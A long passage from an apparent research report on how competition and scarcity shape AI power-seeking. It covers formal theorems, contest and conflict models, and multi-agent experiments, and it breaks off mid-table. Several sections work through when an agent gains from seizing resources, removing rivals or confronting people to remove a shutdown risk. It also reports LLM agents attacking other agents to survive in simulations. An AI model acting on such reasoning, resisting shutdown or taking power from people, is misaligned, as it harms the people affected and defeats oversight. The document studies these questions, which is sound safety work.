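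If the way to "off" also had a 10 per cent chance of leading to the ditch, swapping "off" with room A would match the patterns exactly, and the theorem would apply again. An 11 per cent chance would break the match. Yet such differences barely change the share of goals for which trying for a room is better. With independent, uniform rewards, that share is 65 per cent when only the rooms carry the risk of the ditch and 67 per cent when no option does.

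The theorem applies only where failure rates match exactly, which they seldom do outside a model. Where they differ, anyone who wants to know what most goals favour has to calculate it. Turner and colleagues hope that future work will cover sets of options that are "almost similar".

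## How competition for shared resources changes the incentive

So far, this report has treated other agents only as a hazard, such as owners who might notice a theft and shut the thief down. A rival can also respond to what an agent does by taking a resource first, defending it, trading it or retaliating. Competition therefore affects both what an agent gains from power and what it has to give up to get it.

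### Shared needs and opposed goals

Suppose one program folds proteins, another renders films, and they share ten processors. If the first needs four processors and the second needs five, there are enough for both, and neither needs to take any from the other. If each needs seven, only one can finish on time, so each has an incentive to take processors from the other even though their goals are unrelated.

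Two chess programs that play each other on separate computers share no hardware, but only one can win. Doubling the number of processors to twenty would let the protein program and the film program both finish, but it would not let both chess programs win.

A larger supply doesn't end every conflict over resources, though, because conflict also depends on how much each agent can use. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible can use any amount of steel, so it will always compete with an agent that wants as many thumbtacks as possible.

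### Taking what an agent does not care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent that takes resources from places it doesn't care about. The model divides the universe into regions, each in one of finitely many states. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each, and the resources it assigns to a region determine what it can do there. An action can change the region's state, use up resources or produce new ones. When the agent stops, it scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores. Regions affect one another only through the agent's pool of resources.

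The agent is indifferent to a region if every final state there gets the same score. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that brings in new resources at no lasting cost. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to build but later repay it. (Their formal definition is stricter than the example, because it doesn't allow any single action to reduce the agent's resources.)

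The first theorem concerns an agent that is indifferent to a region with a cheap lunch. If one of the agent's optimal plans leaves enough resources free for the cheap lunch, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from that region, though another may leave it alone. Under the second theorem, every optimal plan takes resources from the region if those resources let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could by any plan without them.

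The third theorem covers an agent that cares somewhat about the region. Suppose an agent wants to prove theorems, each worth 1 to it, and the region contains a farm. The agent can prove 10 theorems without the farm's energy and 13 with it, so the energy is worth 3. If the difference between the best and worst state of the farm is worth 2 to the agent, every optimal plan still takes resources from the farm. If the difference is worth 4, the result no longer applies, and the agent may leave the farm alone.

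In a toy version of the model, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible, but gives some regions more weight than others. If it gives one region no weight, and the others start with enough 0s to use up the energy, it burns all or all but one of that region's bits. If it does give the region weight, it burns the bits there or sets them to 1, leaving at most one 0. In both cases, people who live in the region and prefer some other pattern are worse off.

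Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The assumptions matter more than the proofs. The agent's goal depends only on the final state of the regions, so the agent never loses by being patient and has no objection to taking resources as such. The result of every action is certain. Tarsney objects that results with such specific assumptions about the environment give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

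The most important assumption about competition is that nobody in the region plans a response. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model can include other agents only if the main agent can predict the results of its actions in the regions where those agents live. If an owner fights back, taking the region's resources may itself require substantial resources, and then the theorems no longer apply. They think such resistance is unlikely to protect Earth from a superintelligent machine, since each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds about a hundred million joules of chemical energy in plants and other biomass. These figures show how much the machine could gain, but not how hard it would be to overcome the people who live there.

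Turner and colleagues conjecture that farsighted agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. The model comes closer to supporting this conjecture than their theorems do. To support it more strongly, the model would have to represent the others as agents too.

### POWER in games

In 2021, Stavrianos extended the formal measure to several agents in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project Turner supervised. A single agent's POWER depends on the state of the environment, while a player's POWER in a one-round game depends on what the other players do. It is the best expected reward the player could get by choosing its own action while the others' strategies stay fixed, averaged over the goals it might have.

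In a simple game, one player hides a coin under one of two cups and the other guesses which. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets nothing. If both choose at random, neither can win more than half the time, so each has a POWER of 1/2. Now suppose the hider uses the left cup 70 per cent of the time while the guesser still guesses at random. The guesser could win 70 per cent of the time by always guessing left, so its POWER rises to 0.7. The hider's POWER is still 1/2, so the change raises the total from 1 to 1.2.

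This is a constant-sum game, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same amount, here 1. Stavrianos proves that in any such game the players' total POWER is at least that amount, and equals it only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing its own strategy alone. A player's POWER is the highest reward it could get, which is at least the reward it does get. Since the rewards the players do get add up to the constant, their total POWER can't be lower. Any excess over the constant comes from players' mistakes. When two beginners play chess, for example, both have the power to win, because a perfect player in either seat would beat the other beginner. As players improve, these opportunities disappear and total POWER falls towards the constant. Stavrianos calls this power-scarcity.

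The theorem covers agents with directly opposed goals, a more extreme case than competition for resources. If the protein program needs four of the ten processors and the film program needs five, and neither takes more, both can succeed, so power isn't scarce. But they can't both succeed if each needs seven.

At the other extreme, all players receive the same reward. Stavrianos suspects that their total POWER is then as high as any strategies could make it, but that can't be true for every set of strategies. Suppose two colleagues each get 2 if both use system B, 1 if both use system A and 0 if they use different ones. If both use A, neither can get more than 1 by switching alone, so their total POWER is 2, although it would be 4 if both used B. Agents with shared goals can all be powerful, but they also have to coordinate. A follow-up post, *Game-theoretic alignment in terms of attainable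 utility*, describes only a "partial notion" of non-scarce POWER in such games.

Another limitation of the definition is that a player in a one-round game can't do anything to gain POWER, because its POWER depends on what the others do and not on its own action. The theorem shows that good players with opposed goals cannot all be powerful, but it doesn't show how much any of them should give up to become more powerful. Working that out would require games with several rounds, which Stavrianos left to future work.

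### More rivals, less effort from each

Economists have a simple model of how much to give up. In a lottery contest, often named after the economist Gordon Tullock, each contestant spends something, and its chance of winning the prize equals its share of the total spending. Nobody gets their spending back. If the prize is worth V, and an agent spends x while the others together spend y, its expected gain is

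V × x/(x + y) − x

It should spend more until the last unit adds only one unit of expected prize, which happens when V × y/(x + y)² = 1. If there are n equal contestants, y is (n − 1)x, and each spends

x = (n − 1)V/n²

| Contestants | Spending by each | Total spending | Expected gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | V |
| 2 | 0.25V | 0.50V | 0.25V |
| 3 | 0.22V | 0.67V | 0.11V |
| 5 | 0.16V | 0.80V | 0.04V |
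| 10 | 0.09V | 0.90V | 0.01V |

An agent with no rivals can take the prize by spending almost nothing. The first rival raises the agent's spending to a quarter of the prize's value, but each additional rival lowers it. Ten contestants together waste nine tenths of the prize's value, although each spends less than it would against a single rival.

The last column gives the incentive, which is the agent's gain minus the resources it uses in the attempt. The incentive is V/n², so it falls from the whole prize for a lone agent to a hundredth of the prize for each of ten agents. If taking part also used up a fixed 0.02V, each of ten entrants would be worse off than if it had stayed out. This supports Bostrom's remark that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for agents that compete with others of similar power.

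The result depends on the prize staying the same size. Suppose each of n agents brings holdings worth v, and the winner takes everything. The prize is then nv, and each agent spends (n − 1)v/n, which is half its holdings when there are two agents and 90 per cent when there are ten. Each agent spends more when it has more rivals, because each newcomer adds its holdings to the prize.

### Taking a resource before someone else does

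Competition can also change when an agent acquires something. In the earlier example of a specialised server, buying it immediately gained the agent 0.1 on average, while waiting a month to see whether it was useful gained 0.3.

If there is a probability r that a rival will buy the only such server while the agent waits, waiting is worth only (1 − r) × 0.3, and the agent should buy now once r exceeds two thirds. Five rivals are enough to raise r above that level if each has an independent 20 per cent chance of wanting the server this month. More rivals may therefore make an agent hurry to take an unclaimed resource, even though they would make it spend less in a contest.

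Two agents can also push each other into buying early. Suppose that if both wait and the server proves useful, a coin toss decides which of them may buy it. Each then has an expected payoff of 0.15. If only one waits, it gets nothing, and the agent that buys today has an expected payoff of 0.1. If both try to buy today, a coin toss again decides, and each has an expected payoff of 0.05. Both are better off if both wait, but an agent should wait only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to wait too. Otherwise it should buy today, even though it would prefer that both wait. The same reasoning applies to the other agent, so both may buy early even if neither is greedy or hostile. Political scientists call this a Hobbesian trap.

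When the loss of a resource would be permanent, more patient agents have a stronger incentive to stop rivals from taking it. In the earlier example, an agent that could always rent a server again had little reason to keep an idle one. Suppose instead that a rival has a one in ten chance of permanently taking the last server, which would leave the agent with one possible lasting outcome instead of two. The average expected loss is 0.15 at γ = 0.9 and 1.65 at γ = 0.99, so the more patient agent should give up eleven times as much to keep the server.

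### When patience keeps the peace

Patience can also make rivals less aggressive if they will keep dealing with each other. For example, suppose two programs share a processor at every step, and each can keep to its share or grab more. If both keep to their shares, each gets a payoff of 3. If one grabs, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both grab, they get in each other's way and each gets 1. In a single round, grabbing is better whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would be better off if neither grabbed.

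Now suppose each program keeps to its share until the other grabs, and then grabs at every step from then on. Keeping to its share for ever is worth 3/(1 − γ) to a program. Grabbing is worth 5 now and 1 at each later step. Restraint is therefore at least as good when

3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

which holds when γ is 0.5 or more. At γ = 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and grabbing 14. A patient agent gains little from an extra 2 today if it loses 2 at every later step.

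Randomness can undo this cooperation. If the two programs have a one in five chance at each step of never meeting again, a discount factor of 0.6 has the effect of 0.48, and the threat of punishment is no longer enough to sustain it. Patience doesn't guarantee cooperation either, because if each program expects the other to grab every time, grabbing is the best reply at any discount factor.

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó tested the theory by having people play prisoner's dilemmas in a laboratory. After each round, a random draw decided whether the game continued. The "shadow of the future" is the influence of later rounds on present choices. People behaved significantly less opportunistically when the game was more likely to continue.

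### When patience makes fighting worthwhile

The threat of punishment fails if an agent can remove the only other agent that would punish it. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, showed that in a conflict that develops over time, agents can waste more when they value the future more. They also waste more when they start with more resources, when those resources can grow faster, and when conflict is more effective. The agents in this model spend more on arms but do not choose between war and settlement. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) added that choice in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*. If doing better than an opponent today leads to doing better tomorrow, the rewards of winning a war compound. Agents may then fight even though they know each other's strength and would save resources today by settling.

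*Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) models the trade-off with two agents that compete at every step for a prize worth Y. As long as both remain, each spends e per step on arms to maintain its position. They can divide the prize or fight. A fight destroys D of that step's prize, but the winner keeps the whole prize at every later step and needs no more arms, while the loser gets nothing.

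Fighting therefore loses the pair D once and saves them 2e at every later step. Because the side that gains from a settlement can compensate the other, the agents compare these totals, and they fight when

2e × γ/(1 − γ) > D

This condition has the same form as the one for investing in power. Here the investment is a war, and the return is no longer having to guard against the loser. With e = 30 and D = 30, the agents should fight if γ exceeds one third.

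McBride and Skaperdas turned this example into an experiment with 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each match, the computer paired two students who had not met before, and each chose once between "split" and "flip". If both chose to split, they divided 100 points in every round, and each kept 20 after a fee of 30. If either chose to flip, a virtual coin toss decided the winner, who received 40 points in the first round and 100 in every later one. The loser lost 30 points in the first round and got nothing after that. The instructions did not mention war or conflict. The experimenters varied only the probability that a match would continue after each round, using the same three values as Dal Bó.

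| Chance of another round | Expected points if both split | Expected points from a flip | Choices to flip | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The students chose conflict more than twice as often when there might be more rounds as when there was only one. Settlements fell even more sharply, because one student could force a conflict. The difference in choices between the two higher probabilities of another round is not statistically significant, and the theory predicts conflict at both. Of the 72 students, 39 chose conflict more often at both of these probabilities than when there was only one round.

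The experiment shows that many people recognise and act on these payoffs, but not how often real rivals face them. The rules guaranteed the winner permanent safety, gave the loser no way to recover, and did not let the students change their minds after a settlement. They also fixed the size of the arms fee, e. If e is 0 in the model, even very patient agents have no reason to fight, because they spend nothing on arms during peace. McBride and Skaperdas argue that arms are hard to avoid when nobody can enforce a long-term agreement to disarm. When they let the agents choose how much to spend, a longer future also increases arms spending, making peace even less attractive.

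An agent might also fight because it expects to win more than its present share. Suppose the two programs that share a processor get 3 each per step, and the whole processor is worth 6. One can give up 10 units once to launch an attack that has a 70 per cent chance of permanently removing the other. If the attack fails, the attacker is removed instead. Attacking would bring an average of 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 per step from the next step on, or 1.2 more than sharing. The attack is worthwhile when 1.2 × γ/(1 − γ) exceeds 10, or when the discount factor γ is above 0.89.

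The two programs can then share peacefully only at intermediate levels of patience. Below γ = 0.5, each takes more than its share. Between 0.5 and 0.89, the threat of punishment prevents this, and an attack isn't worthwhile. Above 0.89, each has a reason to remove the other, and if whoever attacks first gets the 70 per cent chance of success, each also has a reason to attack soon. With an even chance of success, an attack would bring an average of only 3 per step, so neither program should launch one, however patient it is.

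### Trade and force between unequal agents

Fighting wastes resources, so rivals can usually gain from a deal. Baliga and Sjostrom, who study the causes of war, quote an older observation that both sides would usually be better off if the expected loser paid the expected winner without a fight. Some critics of the case for AI power-seeking go further. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Waser has argued that cooperation and trade are themselves useful for almost any goal, and Hall has argued that powerful AI systems would behave ethically to benefit from trade.

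Hall appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can write ten programs or inspect ten buildings in an hour, while a person can write one program or inspect five buildings. The person spends an hour inspecting five buildings for the AI in return for two programs, but could have written only one in that time. The AI spends 12 minutes writing the programs and saves 30 minutes of inspections, so it gains 18 minutes.

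But this compares trading only with leaving the person alone. If the electricity that the person uses in that hour could run another copy of the AI for an hour, the AI would gain 60 minutes of work by taking it, compared with 18 by trading. The AI should trade only if it would lose more than 42 minutes of work by taking the electricity. Comparative advantage ensures that a weaker party has something to sell, but not that its work is worth more to the buyer than the resources it needs to live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that agents in their model trade only when they can't get more by force.

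How much an agent can gain by force depends on its relative strength. Suppose two agents enter the earlier contest, but each unit the stronger one spends counts as k units. Each agent then spends kV/(k + 1)², and the stronger one wins with probability k/(k + 1).

| Strength ratio k | Chance that the stronger agent wins | Spending by each | Stronger agent's expected gain | Most the weaker agent can keep in a deal |
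|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.25V | 0.25V | 0.75V |
| 3 | 75% | 0.19V | 0.56V | 0.44V |
| 9 | 90% | 0.09V | 0.81V | 0.19V |
| 99 | 99% | 0.01V | 0.98V | 0.02V |

The last column follows from the one before it, because the stronger agent won't accept less than it expects to gain by fighting. A deal that benefits both sides exists at every ratio, but at 99 to 1 the weaker agent can keep very little. Great inequality reduces spending on conflict, but not the stronger agent's incentive to acquire power. That agent's expected gain approaches the whole prize, as if it had no rival. A peaceful outcome is therefore weak evidence that an agent didn't gain power at others' expense.

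Deterrence can protect a party too weak to win a fight. If that party can do damage worth V to an attacker even while losing, the attack in the last row of the table brings a small loss instead of a gain of 0.98V. But deterrence works only if the attacker expects retaliation and can't prevent it. An agent strong enough to disable its opponent's means of retaliation in a first strike has little to fear from the threat, and the threat gives it a reason to strike first. In McBride and Skaperdas's model, the loser can't retaliate.

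Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore accept Waser's argument only while a machine is not much more powerful than humanity. Once it has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, trading with people may no longer be the most efficient way to get resources from them. This reply is sound for agents that hold back only because of what they could lose in a conflict. It doesn't apply to an agent that objects to taking things by force, because Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model leaves such agents out.

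Outside enforcement can help when two unequal parties could not keep the peace themselves. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that independent courts, checks and balances or other third parties may be necessary to make long-term agreements hold. Building such institutions takes time and money, so they expect people who value the future more to invest more in them. These institutions can protect the weaker party only if the stronger one cannot overpower them.

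### Resources that nobody has claimed

An agent could also avoid conflict by looking for resources elsewhere, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a richer supply elsewhere isn't enough to make it leave Earth alone. If it could gain something from Earth as well, it would take both, unless the losses from taking Earth's resources outweighed the gains. Their argument responds to Tipler's claim that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone.

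This reply is stronger in their model than it might otherwise be, because the agent can act in every region at once. If it had only one ship, it would send it to a richer destination than Earth. The agent's goal also matters. If value is the square root of resources, the first unit is worth 1, but a unit added to 10,000 is worth only 0.005, so even slight resistance would make it not worth taking. Abundance therefore protects the weak from agents whose needs are nearly met, but not from a paperclip maximiser that values every unit equally.

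In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, Potapov (2026) suggests that advanced AI systems could gradually build an industrial base in space. Machines don't need air or farmland, and they could get many raw materials from places like Mars, which has carbon dioxide, water ice and rock. For decades, though, they would depend on Earth for precision parts and specialised tools. Attacking people would cut off that supply when the machines needed it most. Potapov concludes that they might become independent sooner by cooperating.

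This argument applies only to a patient agent. If a base in space takes 30 years to become useful, an agent with an annual discount factor of 0.9 gives its benefits only 4 per cent of their full weight, compared with 74 per cent at 0.99. A farsighted agent may therefore prefer the base, while a short-sighted one would compare only what it could get on Earth.

Potapov starts from a model by Saklakov in which an agent faces a constant risk of shutdown and can accept a one-time loss to remove that risk by confronting people. This resembles the earlier calculation about removing a hazard, except that people choose whether to impose this one. If they see that the agent would gain by confronting them, they have a reason to shut it down first, which gives the agent more reason to act before they do. Potapov argues that independence in space would weaken this cycle, because an agent that relied less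 on Earth would be harder to shut down and so would gain less from confronting people.

Potapov's argument is qualitative, and the agent's growing independence would also reduce what it loses by confronting people. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 receives a reward of 1 per step while it runs and nothing after shutdown. Removing a shutdown risk of 5 per cent per step is worth about 83 to it. If it would lose 100 through confrontation while it depends on Earth, it should cooperate. Once the risk has fallen to 0.5 per cent, removing it is worth only about 33. But if the loss from confrontation has meanwhile fallen to 20, the agent should confront people. Potapov's conclusion holds only if the benefit of confrontation falls at least as fast as the loss, or if the risk of shutdown becomes negligible.

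People who expect the cost to fall faster would have a reason to act while the agent still depended on them. Potapov acknowledges that people may be unable to commit to continued cooperation, and that the agent may be unable to prove it won't exploit a later opportunity. He hopes the prospect of independence would make early cooperation more credible and give people more time for oversight. But that prospect also sets a deadline, after which people could no longer shut the agent down.

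## Experiments on agents that share scarce resources

In the models of rivalry described so far, agents know the payoffs and choose the best reply to each other. Researchers have also observed how agents behave together in small simulated worlds. These experiments can show whether scarcity makes agents take from one another, if nothing else in the design could produce the same behaviour.

### A fast learner and a slow one

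In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) put two agents in gridworlds like the ones they had used to map a single agent's POWER. One agent represents a person, and the other a powerful AI that learns much faster.

To model the difference in speed, the researchers train the agents in turn. First, the human agent learns the best policy for its goal while the AI agent moves at random. The researchers then freeze the human agent's policy, and the AI agent learns the best response to it. They repeat this for many pairs of goals. The AI agent's POWER is the average value of its best response across these pairs, and the human agent's POWER is the average value of its frozen policy against that response.

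The human agent can't adapt to the AI agent, so its score measures how well its existing policy still works. In earlier sections, POWER measured the best an agent could achieve.

The researchers use two correlations. The goal correlation is 1 if the agents have identical rewards and 0 if their rewards are unrelated. The researchers call this measure crude because it could be high overall even if the AI agent's favourite outcome was the worst one for the person. The POWER correlation compares the agents' POWER across all the positions they can occupy together. If it is negative, positions that give one agent more POWER tend to give the other less.

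On a three-by-three grid, agents with identical goals have a POWER correlation of exactly 1, since they always receive the same reward at the same time. The human agent has slightly more POWER when it stands in a corner and the AI agent is in the centre (0.921) than when they swap places (0.914), because the AI agent is the better learner and the human agent benefits more from the AI agent's freedom than from its own.

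When the agents had unrelated goals, the POWER correlation fell to about −0.5. The human agent now had the most POWER when it was in the centre and the AI agent was in a corner. The researchers call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". They then gave the agents the same goal in some cases and unrelated goals in the rest. The POWER correlation reached zero only when the goal correlation was about 0.2, though another way of mixing the goals could give a different threshold.

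Each agent's reward depends on where both agents are, so when the AI agent moves, the human agent faces a new set of rewards. This looks like competition, although the agents consume nothing and, in these first experiments, can stand in the same cell.

A one-step example shows why that matters. Suppose the human agent can move to either of two cells, and all rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. If the AI agent can't move, the human agent takes the better of two rewards, which averages 0.67. If the AI agent can also move to either of two cells, the human agent doesn't know which reward each of its moves will bring, so it can only choose the move with the better average, and it gets 0.62 on average. The AI agent's extra option makes the human agent's choices less reliable, much as random mistakes did in the section on chance.

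The AI agent doesn't have this problem, because it has learned exactly what the human agent will do. Its POWER hardly depends on where the human agent is, which the researchers also attribute to its ability to exploit a fixed policy. Much of the negative correlation at short horizons therefore probably comes from one agent being unable to predict the other, which can happen even when they don't need the same resource.

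### When the agents can block each other

The researchers repeated the experiment in a 31-cell maze, again with unrelated goals. They then added a rule that the two agents couldn't occupy the same cell, so each could block the other.

| Discount factor γ | POWER correlation if agents can share a cell | POWER correlation if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

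The rule reduces the conflict between short-sighted agents. It limits both agents' moves when they stand next to each other, so both have more POWER when they stay apart. In one pair of neighbouring positions, the rule lowers the human agent's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640.

For farsighted agents, the rule makes the conflict worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor, and the AI agent has the most POWER when it is close enough to shut the human agent inside. The human agent's POWER is much lower in those positions. As the researchers raised γ, signs of this blocking appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above 0.9.

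A longer horizon therefore weakened the conflict when the agents couldn't obstruct each other and left it unchanged when they could. The correlations show the direction of the conflict but not its size, so we can't use them to work out how much reward the AI agent should give up to reach the blocking position.

Harris and simonsdsuo describe their results as anecdotal and far short of a systematic study. In early tests, the results also depended fairly strongly on how the AI agent behaved while the human agent trained. The human agent was easier to exploit if it had trained alongside an AI agent that followed a fixed rule than if that agent had moved at random.

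A reader on the forum asked about two agents that want to build the same house but can't see what the other is thinking. Each might protect itself in case the other gets the house wrong, and they could end up fighting over resources despite having the same goal. The researchers replied that their model offers little insight into this case, because the AI agent knows the human agent's policy and the human agent learns without considering the AI.

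Another reader pointed out that a strong position in chess is useful because it lets a player respond to whatever the opponent does, even though each player has only one goal. The model can't represent this either, because it doesn't allow for two roughly equal opponents. A third reader doubted that AI systems would learn so much faster than people in the near term. The researchers agreed that their model suits the limiting case and not the transition to it.

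### Agents that learned to attack

Older experiments used agents that learn by trial and error. These agents weren't trained on human writing, so if they fight over food, they aren't imitating stories about famine.

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a game called Gathering. The players collect apples, each worth a reward of 1, and an apple grows back a fixed time after a player takes it. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Hitting the other player brings no reward, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself.

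The researchers varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a player stayed out after being hit. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples were scarce or when hits removed players for longer. The rules and the learning method were otherwise the same, so scarcity made these agents more aggressive.

The researchers also varied the discount factor γ. More patient agents, those with a higher γ, attacked more readily, which the researchers attribute to the delay between removing a rival and collecting the extra apples. But when apples were very abundant, even patient agents didn't learn to attack, because apples grew back faster than one player could pick them and a player gained nothing by removing the other.

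Suppose each player collects one apple every four steps, and a player alone would collect twice as many. An attack takes five steps, during which the attacker collects nothing, and then keeps the rival away for 25 steps. The attacker gives up 1.25 apples and gains an extra 6.25. Because the gain comes later, attacking is worthwhile only when the discount factor γ is above about 0.87. If the attacker would collect no more apples with the rival away, attacking isn't worthwhile at any γ.

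As in the earlier investment example, the agent gives up something now for a later benefit, in this case the rival's absence. Patience affects that choice only if the rival was taking something the agent could have used.

Agents with larger neural networks also attacked more, probably because aiming at a moving opponent is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, two players earn more by catching prey together than alone. Agents with larger networks cooperated more in this game because cooperation was the harder skill, so more capable agents were not more aggressive in general. Higher discount factors, by contrast, made agents less cooperative in both games.

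### Agents that create their own scarcity

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, made the scarcity of apples depend on what the agents do, whereas in Gathering the designers set it. Twelve agents share a field in which an apple can grow back only if others remain nearby. The chance of regrowth per step is 1 per cent with one or two apples nearby and 10 per cent with more than four. If the agents strip a patch, it stays bare until the game restarts. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps.

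At first the agents moved more or less at random, and the apples lasted. By about the 900th game, they had learned to harvest so efficiently that they exhausted the field halfway through. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples per game as they had at first.

From about the 1,500th game, the agents began to remove one another when apples were scarce, and later also when apples were more plentiful. With some agents always out of the game, fewer were harvesting at any time, and the apples could grow back. The harvest recovered and eventually slightly exceeded its original level. When the researchers disabled the beam that agents used to remove one another, the agents used the field much less sustainably.

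A single agent on a smaller map learned to harvest sustainably. The default discount factor was 0.99 throughout, so impatience probably doesn't explain why twelve agents failed to do so, though the comparison is imperfect because the maps differed. An agent that leaves an apple to help more apples grow back will lose it if another agent takes it first.

In another version, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. It learned to keep the others out of a small territory, where it maintained a healthy stock and collected more than they did. The others depleted the rest of the map. On maps with walls, where a territory was easier to defend, the first agent to learn to exclude the others took most of the reward for a long time.

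This is power-seeking in the sense used here, because the agent gives up time it could have spent eating to gain lasting control of a resource, and the others lose access. Late in training, an individual agent did better by using the beam, whatever the others did, but the group collected the most when seven of the twelve agents did not use it.

### Language models under threat of starvation

A language model has already learned from human text when it receives a prompt describing its situation. Its behaviour under scarcity could therefore come from the payoffs, the prompt's wording or stories in its training text.

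In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed eight models in a world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents that gather food on a grid. Each step uses energy, and an agent that runs out dies. Agents can share energy or kill a neighbour and take what it has. The prompt describes these rules but doesn't tell the agents to survive.

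To test extreme scarcity, the researchers put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models in 50 per cent. The other five models, including GPT-4.1 and two versions of Claude, never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83 per cent of trials.

The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked half the time.

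Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since they became rarer when the model took the situation for a game. The model may instead be continuing whatever kind of story the prompt suggests, which would explain the result at least as well. One sentence in the prompt removed most of the aggression without changing the food, the energy or the consequences of an attack. The prompt also offers the option to "attack and kill" and asks the agents to describe their thoughts and feelings. Replacing "attack and kill" with milder phrases made little difference in preliminary tests, but the agents could still choose to attack.

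Each condition also seems to have had only six trials, since all the reported rates are multiples of one sixth and their spread fits that number. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large in either direction would still occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

The study also doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity. The researchers report the two-agent trials only for a world without food. In their simulations with plenty of food, GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally, but these had up to 60 agents and different starting conditions. A clean test would add food while keeping the two agents and the prompt the same.

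A further experiment makes it less likely that a single survival drive explains the agents' behavior. The researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a zone of lethal poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had attacked in half the earlier trials, always complied. GPT-4.1-mini, which had never attacked, complied only a third of the time. If one drive explained both results, the models that killed to survive should also have avoided the poison.

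The researchers trace the behaviour to training text, in which people constantly reason about staying alive. If they are right, the agents are imitating people. An agent that takes resources through imitation could still do harm, but its behaviour may depend more on how someone describes the situation than on what the agent stands to gain.

### Fisheries and power supplies

Most recent work on scarcity builds on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Theory of Scene* (2026) sets out its rules. A group of agents shares a pool of up to 100 units, such as fish in a lake, for at most 12 rounds. Each round, every agent decides how much to take. What is left then doubles, up to 100, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5.

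Five agents can therefore take 10 units each from a full lake indefinitely. If each takes 15, the remaining 25 grow to only 50, which is too few for the same catch in the next round. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of models in the original experiments sustained the resource, and that most failures came from an inability to reason about the long-term effects of taking too much.

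*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) varied scarcity more carefully, keeping demand fixed and changing only how fast a shared reserve refilled itself. Four copies of one model, from the GPT, Gemini or Grok family, acted as households that produced electricity by day and needed it at night. Each had to keep its own supply going and could draw on the reserve. The agents couldn't communicate or see what the others took.

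When the reserve could refill fast enough to meet demand, all three families preserved it. When demand was 10 or 20 per cent more than the fastest possible refill, all three ran it down. At 20 per cent, the average reserve had fallen below its most productive level by rounds 5 to 7, and the agents later had less electricity for themselves.

Scarcity changed the outcome, but it may have changed the agents' behaviour much less. If every agent asks only for what it needs that night, the reserve lasts when it refills fast enough and runs down when it doesn't, even though the agents follow the same rule. At the higher level of scarcity, demand was 1.2 times the maximum refill, and early requests averaged 1.21 times, nearly equal to demand. The families ranged from 1.04 to 1.48 times, so at least one asked for somewhat less than its demand and at least one asked for more.

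The researchers also calculated that optimal agents with a discount factor of 0.95 would have preserved the reserve, even if they cared only about their own supply. The models' behaviour looked more like that of optimal agents with a lower discount factor, so the researchers compare them to "impatient optimisers". They inferred this impatience from the results and didn't vary the agents' horizon. An agent that valued the future could behave the same way if it misjudged how the reserve refills or how much the others would take.

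In this experiment, a short planning horizon causes the harm. Agents that run down a reserve give up power, because they will have fewer options later. A more farsighted agent would protect the reserve, but it might also have more reason to keep others away from it, as in the apple field.

### Voting on who has to leave

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave the agents in a GovSim fishery a way to take power from each other. Each of the five agents needs 7 fish per round, and an agent that can't cover a shortfall from its savings drops out for good. After each round, the agents can propose laws written as computer code and vote on them. A law can limit catches, move savings between agents or expel a member.

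Rehm compared three lakes, using eight models and five runs of each. In the table, a group counts as surviving if it lasts 12 rounds without anyone starving. The last column comes from a separate test with a fixed law that would expel the voter.

| Lake | Sustainable catch | Survived without laws | Survived with laws | Approved own removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75% | 4% |
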